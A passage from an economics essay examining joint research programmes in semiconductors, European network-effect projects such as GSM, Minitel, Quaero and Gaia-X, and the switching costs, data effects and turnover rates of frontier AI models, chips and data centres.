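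Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American semiconductor companies, six of them members of SEMATECH, from 1970 to 1993. After allowing for each company's age and past spending and for yearly industry-wide changes, they found that membership lowered the share by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. On the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, a reduction of 1.4 points is about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the industry's research. Because the members' research spending included roughly $100 million in dues, their own laboratories spent about $400 million less, or about two dollars less for each dollar of SEMATECH's budget. Irwin and Klenow found no clear effect on investment or productivity.

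*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) found errors in the published results and problems in the data. Its own estimates also pointed to lower spending, but the margins of error were so wide that Flamm and Wang put little trust in them. They also argued that companies that plan research jointly may spend less even without sharing results, if little of their knowledge would have reached rivals anyway. A fall in spending therefore cannot show what SEMATECH did or whether it deserved a subsidy.

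Flamm and Wang put more weight on the fact that members paid more after federal funding ended in 1996 than they had before. SEMATECH thus outlasted its founding subsidy, although Texas and New York later supported it (Flamm 2009, *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*).

### How a shared roadmap worked

Joint research is slow because members have to agree on topics and new machines take years to develop. The American industry dealt with this by agreeing years in advance on what later generations of chips would need. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) defines a roadmap as a set of shared performance targets, the alternative technologies and milestones for reaching them, and a common path for research.

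In November 1992 about 200 specialists from companies, universities and government met in Texas to write a 15-year roadmap. Gordon Moore, the chairman of Intel, led the meeting. Eleven groups worked on subjects such as lithography, materials and factory design, and compared their plans as they went. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) gives the overall targets, some of which appear below.

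| | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (micrometres) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Memory chip capacity (bits) | 16 million | 64 million | 256 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion |
| Memory chip area (mm²) | 132 | 200 | 320 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Processing cost per cm² | $4.00 | $3.90 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.60 | $3.50 |

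These targets imply that the processing cost per bit would fall about 150-fold, ignoring faulty chips. A 1992 memory chip would cost about $5.30 to process (1.32 cm² × $4.00) and a 2007 chip about $35, but the later chip would hold about 1,000 times as much. The planners also allotted 35 per cent of the processing cost to lithography. Before any chipmaker had designed the product, an equipment supplier could work out the performance and price its machine had to reach.

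The planners set a performance target but left the method open. In 1987 specialists listed X-rays as an option for printing 0.35-micrometre features. By 1994 the industry had decided to improve its existing light-based method instead. Suppliers of other methods lost money on their research, but the target stayed useful. The VLSI planners had also expected electron beams or X-rays to replace light, but chipmakers kept using light for decades.

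A roadmap reduces L/G, the lag divided by the length of a generation, by letting a project aim at a future product instead of today's best. If that product is due in H years, the project arrives (L − H)/G generations late. With three-year generations, a machine that takes six years to develop is two generations late if its designers aim at current products, and on time if they aim six years ahead. This works only if the forecast is accurate. If generations shorten to two years, the product expected in six years is due in four, and the machine arrives one generation late.

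The industry did speed up, partly because of SEMATECH, whose managers adopted a plan in 1992 to cut the time between new manufacturing processes from three years to two. The first process after that to depart from the old timetable, with features of 0.25 micrometres, came a year early, and the 1997 roadmap adopted two-year intervals. Flamm attributes about half of the fall in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing, and one-sixth to one-third of that half, or roughly 8 to 17 per cent of the whole fall, to the faster cycle. Competition was also growing at the time, so the roadmap was probably not the only cause of the faster cycle.

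The length of a product generation is therefore partly a choice that companies make together. After the industry moved to two-year generations, some companies wanted to slow down, but none would do so unless it could be sure its rivals would too. With the shorter generations, an outsider that aimed at current products and had a six-year lag would have been three generations behind instead of two.

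Each group had its own reasons to cooperate. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his colleagues promoted the roadmaps because Intel could keep improving its chips only if other companies improved their materials and machines in time. A 1984 law gave registered research consortia partial protection from American antitrust rules. From the late 1990s, chip industry associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined the Americans in writing an international roadmap.

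### From JESSI and IMEC to ASML

JESSI, the Joint European Submicron Silicon Initiative, was Europe's main answer to the Japanese and American programmes. It covered many separate projects on chips, equipment and materials, so it could continue when Philips, in financial trouble, abandoned one of the main memory-chip projects in 1990. JESSI did not make its member companies leaders in advanced chips, and the successors of those companies, Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, concentrate on less advanced types.

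The Flemish government founded IMEC, a chip research laboratory in Leuven, in 1984. Companies could choose which IMEC projects to fund, whereas SEMATECH's original members all paid for a common programme. IMEC's budget stayed under €50 million until the mid-1990s and then grew almost fivefold in ten years. By 2005 it was about twice SEMATECH's. Chipmakers with no stake in the Belgian economy kept buying IMEC's research, which is good evidence of its quality.

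ASML also began in 1984, as a joint venture between Philips and the equipment maker ASM. Garcia Calvo and Hancké report that the Dutch government brokered the venture and provided initial research money. According to CORDIS's *Extreme UV concept lithographic development system*, each lithography machine ASML sold could make several generations of chips, and customers could upgrade it. A machine maker's product generations therefore last longer than its customers' do, which leaves more time for joint research.

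In 1997 ASML began work on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength to print finer lines. Lenses and air absorb this light, so the machine has to use mirrors in a vacuum. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of it. After six mirrors, about 12 per cent remains (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12), so the machine needs a very powerful light source.

ASML started the EUCLIDES project with Carl Zeiss and Oxford Instruments in 1998 to find out whether an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine was possible. The European Commission's contribution was small, according to Photonics Online's *European Group to Focus on UV Lithography*. The partners did not compete with each other. Zeiss worked on mirrors, Oxford Instruments on a light source, and ASML on the whole system and the vacuum parts. *EUCLIDES* (Kaiser and Ockwell, 1999), written by employees of Zeiss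 and Oxford Instruments, reported that Zeiss had made mirrors close to the final specification.

The partners also compared two light sources. Oxford Instruments proposed a synchrotron, a ring in which magnets bend the path of electrons, making them give off light, and expected it to be cheaper to run. The alternative, which ASML's commercial machines use, was to fire a laser at tiny droplets to create a glowing plasma. Because EUCLIDES had studied both, ASML did not depend on its partner's preferred design.

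Most of the early money came from America. In 1997, Intel and several competitors formed a company, EUV LLC, and hired three US government laboratories to develop EUV lithography. Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation* puts the cost at $300 million, paid by industry. The Dutch company ASML joined in 1999. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* concludes that ASML commercialised a technology that US government laboratories had pioneered, largely with Intel's money.

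European governments continued to help after EUCLIDES. A French programme built a test bench, Germany approved a €60 million grant, and a project under MEDEA+, one of JESSI's successors, produced two full test machines for research centres in 2006. Later private investment was far larger. Intel agreed in 2012 to put about $4.1 billion into ASML, partly in exchange for 15 per cent of its shares, and Samsung and TSMC also invested.

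Chipmakers started using EUV in large-scale production in 2019, 22 years after ASML began its programme. The industry's roadmap had once pointed to EUV for chips after 2007, so the machines arrived about 12 years, or six generations, late. ASML survived the delay because it kept selling older types of machine and no competitor delivered an EUV machine sooner.

ASML's lead is now so large that the United States is supporting a potential supplier to the company. In December 2025, the Commerce Department announced a preliminary agreement to invest $150 million in xLight, a start-up that hopes to fit its light source into ASML's machines, according to insideHPC's *Taking on ASML* (2025).

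### Would the companies have done the work anyway?

The VLSI project appears to have added research that would not otherwise have happened, since its annual budget was two or three times what the five companies could have spent on chip research themselves. Texas Instruments' chief executive said that his company could afford the same sum alone, but the Japanese companies spent less.

The case for SEMATECH's subsidy is weaker. Members were willing to pay after 1996, which suggests that the work was valuable but also that they could have paid earlier. Still, they might not have agreed to start without public money, because they were rivals with little experience of working together and nobody yet knew whether the results would justify the dues. ASML's case is mixed, since private money paid for most of EUV's development but governments helped bring the partners together.

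Large companies also gained most from the rules. A company with $50 million in sales paid 2 per cent of its sales in SEMATECH dues, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5 per cent. Until 1991, SEMATECH made non-members wait a year to buy equipment developed with its help. VLSI's organisers left out Oki, which was in financial trouble, and consumer electronics makers such as Sony and Sharp. Flamm and Wang cite a study of share prices which found that SEMATECH's technical announcements helped members that made both chips and computers, did little for specialist chipmakers such as Intel, and may have helped some non-members.

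Europe's research success also did not bring leading-edge factories. By 2009 Belgium still had no major chip or equipment plant, even though Flanders had founded IMEC to create a local industry. In 2022 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips smaller than 10 nanometres on a commercial scale, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle*. Intel has since made advanced chips in Ireland, but no European-owned company makes them. European companies did not invest in such factories, and a research programme could not make them invest. ASML succeeded because it needed to build machines, not chip factories, and could sell them worldwide.

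### What another field would need

The same arrangement would work elsewhere only if engineers could describe useful progress several generations ahead in numbers they can check. Chipmakers could do this with line widths and costs, but the Fifth Generation planners could not do it for reasoning. Kim and Hart's class of technologies suited to cooperating firms, which includes memory chips, is defined without this condition, but frontier AI would also have to meet it.

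Members also need shared problems that don't decide which of them wins customers. Manufacturing equipment met that condition because every chipmaker bought it and most competed on chip design, price and how well they ran their factories. Partners that do different jobs, like those in EUCLIDES, have even less reason to limit their cooperation.

The leading companies have to take part, because followers writing a roadmap could only guess at the leaders' pace. SEMATECH's members accounted for at least three-quarters of American chip sales, and the later international roadmap included all the major producers. Leaders will join only if competition law allows it and they depend on suppliers or research that none of them can provide alone.

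Finally, somebody must be ready to turn the results into products. The Japanese companies already had chip factories, and ASML already had customers. A government can pay for a laboratory without either, as Flanders did, but most of the factories and profits may then go to other countries.

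## Network effects in mobile phones, search, cloud and AI models

Mobile phones, search engines and cloud services all change faster than aircraft, yet Europe's pooled projects in these fields had very different results. GSM, a mobile phone standard that European telephone administrations began developing in 1982, spread across the world. The search engine Quaero and the cloud project Gaia-X never seriously challenged the American leaders. Besides the speed of change, the results depended on network effects and on whether the Europeans agreed on a common system before a rival had gathered most of the users.

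### How an equally good product can lose

One user's choice can benefit other users in three ways.

| Kind of network effect | How one more user helps the others | Why an equally good newcomer loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to user | They can reach one more person | Its first customers have nobody to contact | Telephones |
| Through complementary products | More firms write software or make accessories | Few programs run on it | Phone operating systems |
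| Through data | The supplier learns from their behaviour and improves the product | It has less to learn from, so its quality falls behind | Search engines |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person values a product at its own quality, measured in points, plus 40 points multiplied by the share of all users who have it. If the leader has 90 per cent of users and the newcomer has 10 per cent, the network adds 36 points to the leader's product and 4 to the newcomer's, so the newcomer's own quality must be more than 32 points higher before any one person gains by switching. The newcomer would need no such advantage if everybody switched on the same day, but usually nobody can organise that.

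The speed of technical change affects this calculation through product quality. If each product generation adds 10 points, the newcomer has to be more than three generations ahead to win users one at a time. A newcomer that arrives a generation late has to make up 42 points instead of 32. Fast change therefore helps an entrant with better technology and further harms one that trails. The handicap shrinks if people can easily use both products at once, or if the two products work together. A small mobile operator, for example, loses little by being small, because its customers can call everyone else's.

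A newcomer's disadvantage in data depends on how soon the gains from extra data diminish. If every doubling of data adds one point of quality, a leader with 16 times as much data stays four points ahead for as long as that ratio lasts. If extra data stops helping beyond a certain volume, the newcomer catches up when it reaches that volume.

Switching costs can also keep customers with a supplier, but they are not network effects. A company that keeps ten years of records in one supplier's format would find it expensive to leave even if that supplier had no other customers. Unlike switching costs, a network effect also draws new customers to the leading supplier.

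### GSM

In the early 1980s a mobile phone from one European country usually did not work in the next. Thomas Haug, who chaired the group that designed GSM from 1982 to 1992, describes in *The Road To GSM* (2007) a fragmented market of telephone monopolies that used many different frequency bands. In 1979 an international conference had allocated a new band above 890 MHz to mobile phones, which gave the monopolies a chance to start again together. This case fits Garcia Calvo and Hancké's theory that governments can build new institutions more easily where no existing ones govern a technology.

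In 1982, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries proposed a common mobile phone system at the 26-country European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT). According to Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker, Haug recalled that the proposers feared being stuck with incompatible systems until the end of the century. CEPT then set up a working group, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, whose initials, GSM, became the name of the standard.

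CEPT started the GSM project, although some accounts credit the European Union, which did not exist until 1993. The EU's predecessor, the European Community, supported the project later, and most of the Nordic countries did not belong to it. *Our history*, by the mobile operators' association GSMA, dates the endorsement by heads of state to 1986, and *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development* (Hillebrand, 2007) lists a 1987 Community directive on using the 900 MHz band for GSM. Also in 1987, CEPT's directors-general decided to found a permanent standards institute, ETSI, which took over the work. CEPT's members had complied with its standards voluntarily and, by Haug's account, often poorly.

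The engineers compared candidate designs on six criteria, including voice quality, efficient use of radio spectrum and the cost of a phone. They chose a digital system in which callers take turns on a channel in very short time slots. A political dispute arose over whether each channel should be narrow, with few callers, or broad, with many. In the French-German partnership, the technical staff preferred narrow channels and their superiors preferred broad ones. At a meeting in Madeira in 1987, the administrations split 13 to 2 in favour of narrow channels, which became their working assumption. The politicians accepted this in May.

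In September 1987, 15 operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum committing them to build GSM networks by 1991. Because they committed together, each operator knew its customers would be able to use their phones abroad, and manufacturers knew they could sell the same equipment in 13 countries. Operators signed ten infrastructure contracts in autumn 1988, after the GSM group completed its first full specifications.

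The first commercial networks opened in 1992, about five years after the main design decisions. The next generation's first network opened in 2001, so the lag from design to launch was a little over half a generation, about the same as for Unidata's computers. But operators and manufacturers only had to freeze the interface, the rules that let phones and networks communicate. Handset makers could keep improving everything else, and pocket-sized phones replaced bulky ones without a change to the standard. Network effects also make each generation of the interface last longer, because people are reluctant to abandon a system that everyone else uses.

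GSM then spread well beyond the governments that had arranged its first orders. Telstra, the Australian operator, joined the memorandum in 1993. By 1996 there were 167 networks in 94 countries, and by 2005 GSM had more than 1.5 billion connections and three-quarters of the world market. Operators outside Europe could have bought other systems, so their choice of GSM is strong evidence of its success.

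The radio standard did not protect European phone makers permanently. Nokia led the world in handsets for over a decade, but Apple's iPhone and Google's Android attracted the app developers, and Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014. Nokia's phones could still call everyone else's, but they lost to a network effect that worked through complementary products such as apps, which the standard did not cover.

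### Minitel

France created a national network effect with Minitel, a small terminal that connected to online services over the telephone line. The state telephone administration began distributing it nationwide in 1982, and French manufacturers supplied the terminals. Such systems are hard to start because few people want a terminal without services and few firms will offer services without users. The administration therefore gave the terminals away, at first in place of the printed telephone directory. From 1984 it also charged for many services through the phone bill and passed much of the money on to the firms that provided them. France eventually had about nine million terminals and some 25,000 services, including train bookings, banking and chat.

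Minitel's network effect did not extend beyond France. Britain and West Germany had their own online systems, Prestel and Bildschirmtext, which did not work with Minitel, so a French service could not easily gain customers there. The World Wide Web worked across borders, and publishers anywhere could open a site without a telephone company's permission. By the late 1990s, a French household that bought a computer could reach far more services than Minitel offered. Speed also played a part, since personal computers improved every year while Minitel's free terminals remained simple text screens. France Télécom closed the service in 2012.

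Minitel succeeded by most measures for more than ten years. The subsidy worked because one administration controlled the network, the terminals and the billing, but it had that control only in France. GSM's sponsors gave up that control and gained a much larger network.

### Quaero and Theseus

Google could learn from each search which results people clicked. In 2024 a US federal court found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its competitors combined, and collected as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing did in more than 17 years. Google also paid phone and browser companies to make its search engine the default, so data was not its only advantage. But Microsoft struggled for years with Bing, and its money and skilled engineers were not enough to overcome Google's lead.

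France and Germany announced Quaero in 2005 and split over it the next year. The German engineers wanted a text search engine, while the French wanted one for images, sound and video. Many of the Germans also disliked building a project around opposition to Google. France continued with 23 partners under the electronics company Thomson, and the European Commission (2008) approved €99 million of French aid for what it called the automatic processing of multimedia content. The press still presented the project as a challenge to Google, as in DW's *I Search, Therefore I Am* (2008), which also reported that a lack of money had kept it from starting.

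By then the intended customers had changed. Mail & Guardian's *France to give €99m to search-engine project* (2008) lists television companies, filmmakers and post-production firms, and Advanced Television's *EC OK's Thomson's Quaero* (2008) reports that Quaero would help Thomson extend its range of video distribution systems. Chalmers calls the change "mission creep" in Works in Progress. It may also have been a sensible retreat, because a film archive searching its footage gains little from other people using the same software, so Quaero's technology could be useful there without overcoming Google's network effect.

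The German partners started a separate project, Theseus. DW's *Competition for Google?* (2007) reports that it involved 22 companies, universities and other organisations and had €120 million of government aid. The money would go first to large firms such as SAP and Siemens, which were to act as "icebreakers" for smaller ones. Gain's *Aid Package For Theseus Web 3.0 Project May Need Boost* quotes a technology analyst who thought it would take billions of dollars a year to reinvent the internet, as the project's spokesman promised to do.

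Quaero's full budget was €199 million over five years, or about €40 million a year. That was about $60 million at the time, or 2 per cent of the roughly $2.8 billion Google spent on research and development in 2008. With so little money and no popular web search service, Quaero never got far enough for anyone to see whether network effects would have defeated it. It is better evidence about unclear aims and small budgets. Bing is a better test of network effects because it was a finished product that anyone could use for free.

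### Gaia-X

Cloud computing has weaker network effects than search, but high switching costs. A company that rents computing from Amazon writes its software around Amazon's databases and security tools, so it would have to rewrite parts of that software to leave. Science|Business' *New Franco-German cloud computing project to set standards* calls this difficulty a major reason for the dominance of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Complementary products add a network effect, because software firms and trained staff concentrate on the most popular clouds.

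France and Germany launched Gaia-X to weaken that hold, but its purpose was unclear from the start. In Fortune (2019) the French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, stressed the benefits of pooling industrial data. In June 2020 the Reuters report in TechCentral said the project was not meant as a direct rival to the American clouds and would set common rules, including some to make changing supplier easy. Three months later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to build "a European cloud" based on Gaia-X, according to Urgent Communications' *Cloud burst*.

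Francesco Bonfiglio, who ran the Gaia-X association in its early years, told the AI Now Institute that some members wanted a European hyperscaler, others restrictions on American companies, and others a body to set compulsory standards. He blames lobbying from inside and outside for diluting the requirements, but says competition law required the association to admit American companies. Scaleway, one of the 22 founders, left in 2021, although Computer Weekly counted more than 300 other organisations that had joined. Forrester's *Gaia-X And The Sovereign Cloud* concluded that the project had produced only limited proofs of concept, even though working prototypes had been due by summer 2021.

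In *A European ecosystem for creating value from data*, Weiss and Sprenger, who helped run Gaia-X, argued against building another Airbus. They wrote that a single large platform wins where millions of customers want the same service, and that a European copy would be "a futile attempt" to compete there. They thought Europe could instead have many providers, working under common rules, serve thousands of specialised uses that are each too small to attract a large platform. The weakness in this argument is that specialised software also needs ordinary storage and computing, which its makers can rent from Amazon.

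European cloud providers had already lost much of their home market. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that their share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and then held steady. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. The three American leaders held 70 per cent. Bonfiglio reports a steeper fall, from 26 to 10 per cent between 2017 and 2020. Most of the loss therefore came before Gaia-X had any working output, so the project cannot have caused much of the decline, though it probably did little to slow it. Kilcoyne blames speed, noting that the American companies launched hundreds of services while European firms waited for Gaia-X.

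By 2026 Gaia-X had become a set of rules and tools for sharing data. Its main product, the Trust Framework, automatically checks who a participant is and whether a service meets stated conditions. Companies use it in data spaces, shared systems in which each member decides who may see its data and for what purpose. Computertrends' *Gaia-X vstupuje do druhé sezony* reports that 11 approved organisations run the checks and that Gaia-X has connected five groups of users through them.

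Uptake of Gaia-X has been modest. CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, promised up to 3,000 compliant services by November 2025. According to Gaia-X (2026), the catalogue held just over 600 in April 2026, and only 14 met the strictest level of its label, which is open only to companies with headquarters in the EU. Gaia-X also counted more than 200 projects, some of them experimental.

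About 400 people attended the Gaia-X summit in Vienna in November 2026. The outgoing chief executive, Ulrich Ahle, acknowledged there that the components were not yet of industrial grade, according to OKDiario's *Gaia-X abre una nueva etapa en Viena*. The association says that few data spaces have reached industrial scale and plans to fix this by the end of 2027. OTS's *Gaia-X-Summit 2026 ebnet den Weg für Europas Übergang zu souveränen intelligenten Datenökosystemen* (2026) lists an open-source connector for joining a data space among the next steps. Public money is also running out, and a Spanish programme that spent about €500 million on data spaces ended in August.

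GSM and Gaia-X both created shared rules rather than shared products, but GSM's members could bring customers with them. When a national telephone monopoly signed the 1987 memorandum, a whole country's mobile users would follow, and governments had already reserved the radio band. Gaia-X's members could not commit anyone else to use its rules, and the companies they hoped to attract already had cloud suppliers. Its most successful offshoot, the German car industry's Catena-X, came closer to GSM's advantage because large carmakers can press their suppliers to join. Governments could still supply some of the missing demand, and in November 2026 members of the European Parliament wanted public bodies to buy more European cloud services, according to Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026).

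### Changing AI models is often easy

AI models produce ordinary text, pictures and computer code, which anybody can read or run regardless of which model they use. Someone can send a report written by Claude to a colleague who uses ChatGPT, so the user-to-user effect is very weak. OpenAI added group conversations to ChatGPT in late 2025, and such features could strengthen the effect if people started to use chatbots mainly to talk to one another.

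Many customers also use several models at once. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 corporate technology chiefs in 2025 and found that 37 per cent used five or more models, up from 29 per cent a year before. Software developers can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, because many suppliers accept requests in OpenAI's format and intermediaries sell access to hundreds of models through one account. But a prompt that works well with one model may work less well with another, so companies still have to test before they switch.

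Market shares have moved much faster in AI models than in cloud computing. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models had fallen from 50 to 27 per cent in two years, while Anthropic's had risen from 12 to 40 per cent. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so its exact figures deserve caution. In cloud infrastructure, Google gained three percentage points and Amazon lost three in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a change that *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) describes as significant. Anthropic, founded in 2021, entered the top ten of the same cloud ranking.

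Consumers have moved too. Similarweb, which measures internet traffic, estimated that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot sites fell from about 87 per cent in January 2025 to about 65 per cent a year later, while Google's Gemini's share rose from about 6 to about 21 per cent. The figures show that the leader was vulnerable to a strong competitor, but Google could promote Gemini through its search engine and Android phones, which a new company could not have done.

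### Lock-in is growing around the models

Menlo's mid-2025 survey also supports the opposite reading. Only 11 per cent of companies had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Market shares can shift quickly even if few customers leave, because new customers choose differently and existing ones spend more with a second supplier. Low switching may also mean that customers were satisfied, since they could often get a better model without changing supplier.

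Stored memory makes it harder to switch AI assistants. From April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's past conversations to tailor its answers to that person's work, tastes and earlier questions. This is a switching cost rather than a network effect, since one person's history does nothing for anybody else. It is fairly low so far, because users can ask one assistant to write down what it knows about them and paste the result into another. Anthropic has built a tool for importing such summaries into Claude. People can also grow attached to a particular model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days.

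Companies that use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, lose more by switching models. They write detailed instructions, connect the agent to internal systems and test it for mistakes, and much of that work is specific to one model. Technology chiefs told Andreessen Horowitz that these agents were making them more reluctant to switch. If each supplier also had its own way of connecting agents to outside software, software firms would write connections for the most popular model first, which would create a strong network effect through complementary products.

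A shared standard has so far limited that effect. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to databases and other tools, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. A software firm can write one connection that works with many models, much as a GSM phone works on many networks. Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Companies agreed on this standard without a government project. Gaia-X now wants agents from different systems to identify themselves and exchange data under its rules, but has not yet demonstrated this publicly.

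Whoever owns the software around the model may have the stronger hold on customers. Bonfiglio calls Microsoft's dominance in office software "total" because Microsoft combines email, files and video calls in one package. Microsoft sells its AI assistant, Copilot, inside that package, and in September 2025 it began offering Anthropic's models there alongside OpenAI's. Customers could then switch models but could not easily leave Microsoft. A new company might therefore build an equally good model and still find that its potential customers reach AI through a competitor's office software, phone or cloud.

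### Data from users

A data effect is possible in AI because developers can train on what their users do. OpenAI can train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking its personal users to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Both companies exclude business customers' data by default, which removes some of the most valuable training material.

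Coding tools provide the clearest example. Cursor, a code editor, predicts what a programmer will type next and records whether the programmer accepts the suggestion. In September 2025 the company said that it handled over 400 million requests for these predictions a day and used the responses to train new versions, sometimes several times a day. One new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the last, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. A newcomer with no users could not copy that method. But these figures compare two versions of Cursor's own product, so they do not measure its advantage over a rival that trained its model in another way.

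The evidence points to a weaker network effect for general AI models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, although DeepSeek had far fewer users than OpenAI's hundreds of millions. Developers can train models on published text, on problems whose answers a computer can check, and on the outputs of other companies' models, a method called distillation. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. If so, competitors can obtain some of what a leading company learns from its users, whereas Google kept its record of search clicks to itself.

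None of the three network effects is yet strong in AI models. The data effect is the most likely to become strong, and it is already visible in products such as code editors, where users react often and in ways that are easy to interpret. It would matter more if developers ran short of other training material or found ways to learn from agents' long tasks, where a company can observe whether the work succeeded. Customers now stay mostly because of switching costs and control of the software through which they reach the models. A pooled project with an equally good model would face a smaller handicap than Quaero would have faced against Google, if it had a way to reach users.

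## How fast each layer of frontier AI turns over and what it costs

A newcomer with an equally good AI model could win customers, but the model would soon fall behind. The money wasted depends on what else goes out of date with it. Training and running a model takes chips, buildings to house them, electricity and skilled people, and these age at very different speeds. The table gives figures for late 2026. Costs are per gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, because the industry measures a site by the electric power its equipment can draw.

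| Layer | Length of a generation | Capital needed | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | About six weeks in first place; three to ten months until an open-weight model catches up | Perhaps $1 billion per large model | AI laboratories, from sales and private investors |
| Chips | One year between Nvidia's designs; estimates of useful life run from one year to nine | About $30 billion per gigawatt | Cloud companies, from profits and increasingly from debt |
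| Data centres | Under two years to build the largest; decades of use | About $14 billion per gigawatt, without the chips | Cloud companies and specialist developers |
| Power supply | Often years to connect; decades of use | Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year per gigawatt | Utilities and site owners |
| Staff | Careers span many models, but methods change | No reliable figure; less than computing | AI laboratories |

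### Models

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, puts the average time in first place at 41 days.

Epoch AI's scores give a similar result. Between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and that of GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, six models took first place, an average of one every 43 days. OpenAI made five of them and Google made the other, so a company can stay in front much longer than any of its models. Most of the gains were smaller than the index's margin of error, so few customers would have had a strong reason to switch each time.

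Release dates exaggerate the pace in the same way. OpenAI released a new version of its main model about every 65 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic updated its Opus models about every 74 days from Opus 4 to Opus 4.8. But GPT-5.1 scored no higher than GPT-5, released three months earlier.

More companies were also competing for the lead in 2026. In June, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 60 points, four ahead of the next model. By mid-July, six laboratories had models above 50 points, and OpenAI was one point behind the leader. According to Artificial Analysis, only one or two laboratories had been at the front for most of the period since late 2022.

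Prices fall even when the ranking stays the same. Epoch AI's September 2026 study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of a given score falls 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely with the test. One earlier estimate cited in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) put the yearly fall at 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. *The Price of Progress*, which assembles a large set of past and current prices for running AI benchmarks, also warns that much of the progress on advanced tests came from using more expensive models.

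The prices customers pay have fallen more slowly. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had dropped by nearly 60 per cent since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). At that rate, prices would fall about sixfold in a year. The fall is smaller than Epoch AI's figure, probably in part because customers move to better models instead of buying the same performance more cheaply.

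Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly longer than the three months it had found in October 2025. Its *Open-weight models* gives longer delays for particular skills, including six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. A British government institute put the cyber delay at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

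The measured lag of open models behind closed ones depends as much on the choice of test as on the choice of skill. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the tests they can see. Two indexes also give different lags for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that it matched a closed model 3.4 months older on Artificial Analysis's index. On Epoch AI's index, it scored just below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months older.

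Open-weight models have nevertheless become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Open models are also getting smaller. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted that one with 27 billion weights came within a point of two others with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion.

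Training costs are harder to establish because developers seldom publish them. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and released at least five models in that time. If all of that money had gone to training those models, they would have cost at most about $1.8 billion each on average. Much of the computing went to serving customers, so $1 billion is a plausible round figure for a large model.

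Entering the field at last year's standard is much cheaper than entering at this year's because it takes far less computing. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 500 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train in 2025, though this figure is speculative, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10 trillion trillion, or about a fiftieth as many. DeepSeek's model scored higher on the index nine months after Grok 4.

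### The dispute over how long chips last

Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, used to release a new design every 18 to 24 months and now releases one every year, according to Fortune (2025). It presented its latest system, Rubin, in January 2026 and earned nearly $20 billion from the first production shipments in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A site that orders chips two years before it opens will therefore open with chips about two designs old, unless it can switch to newer ones under its contract.

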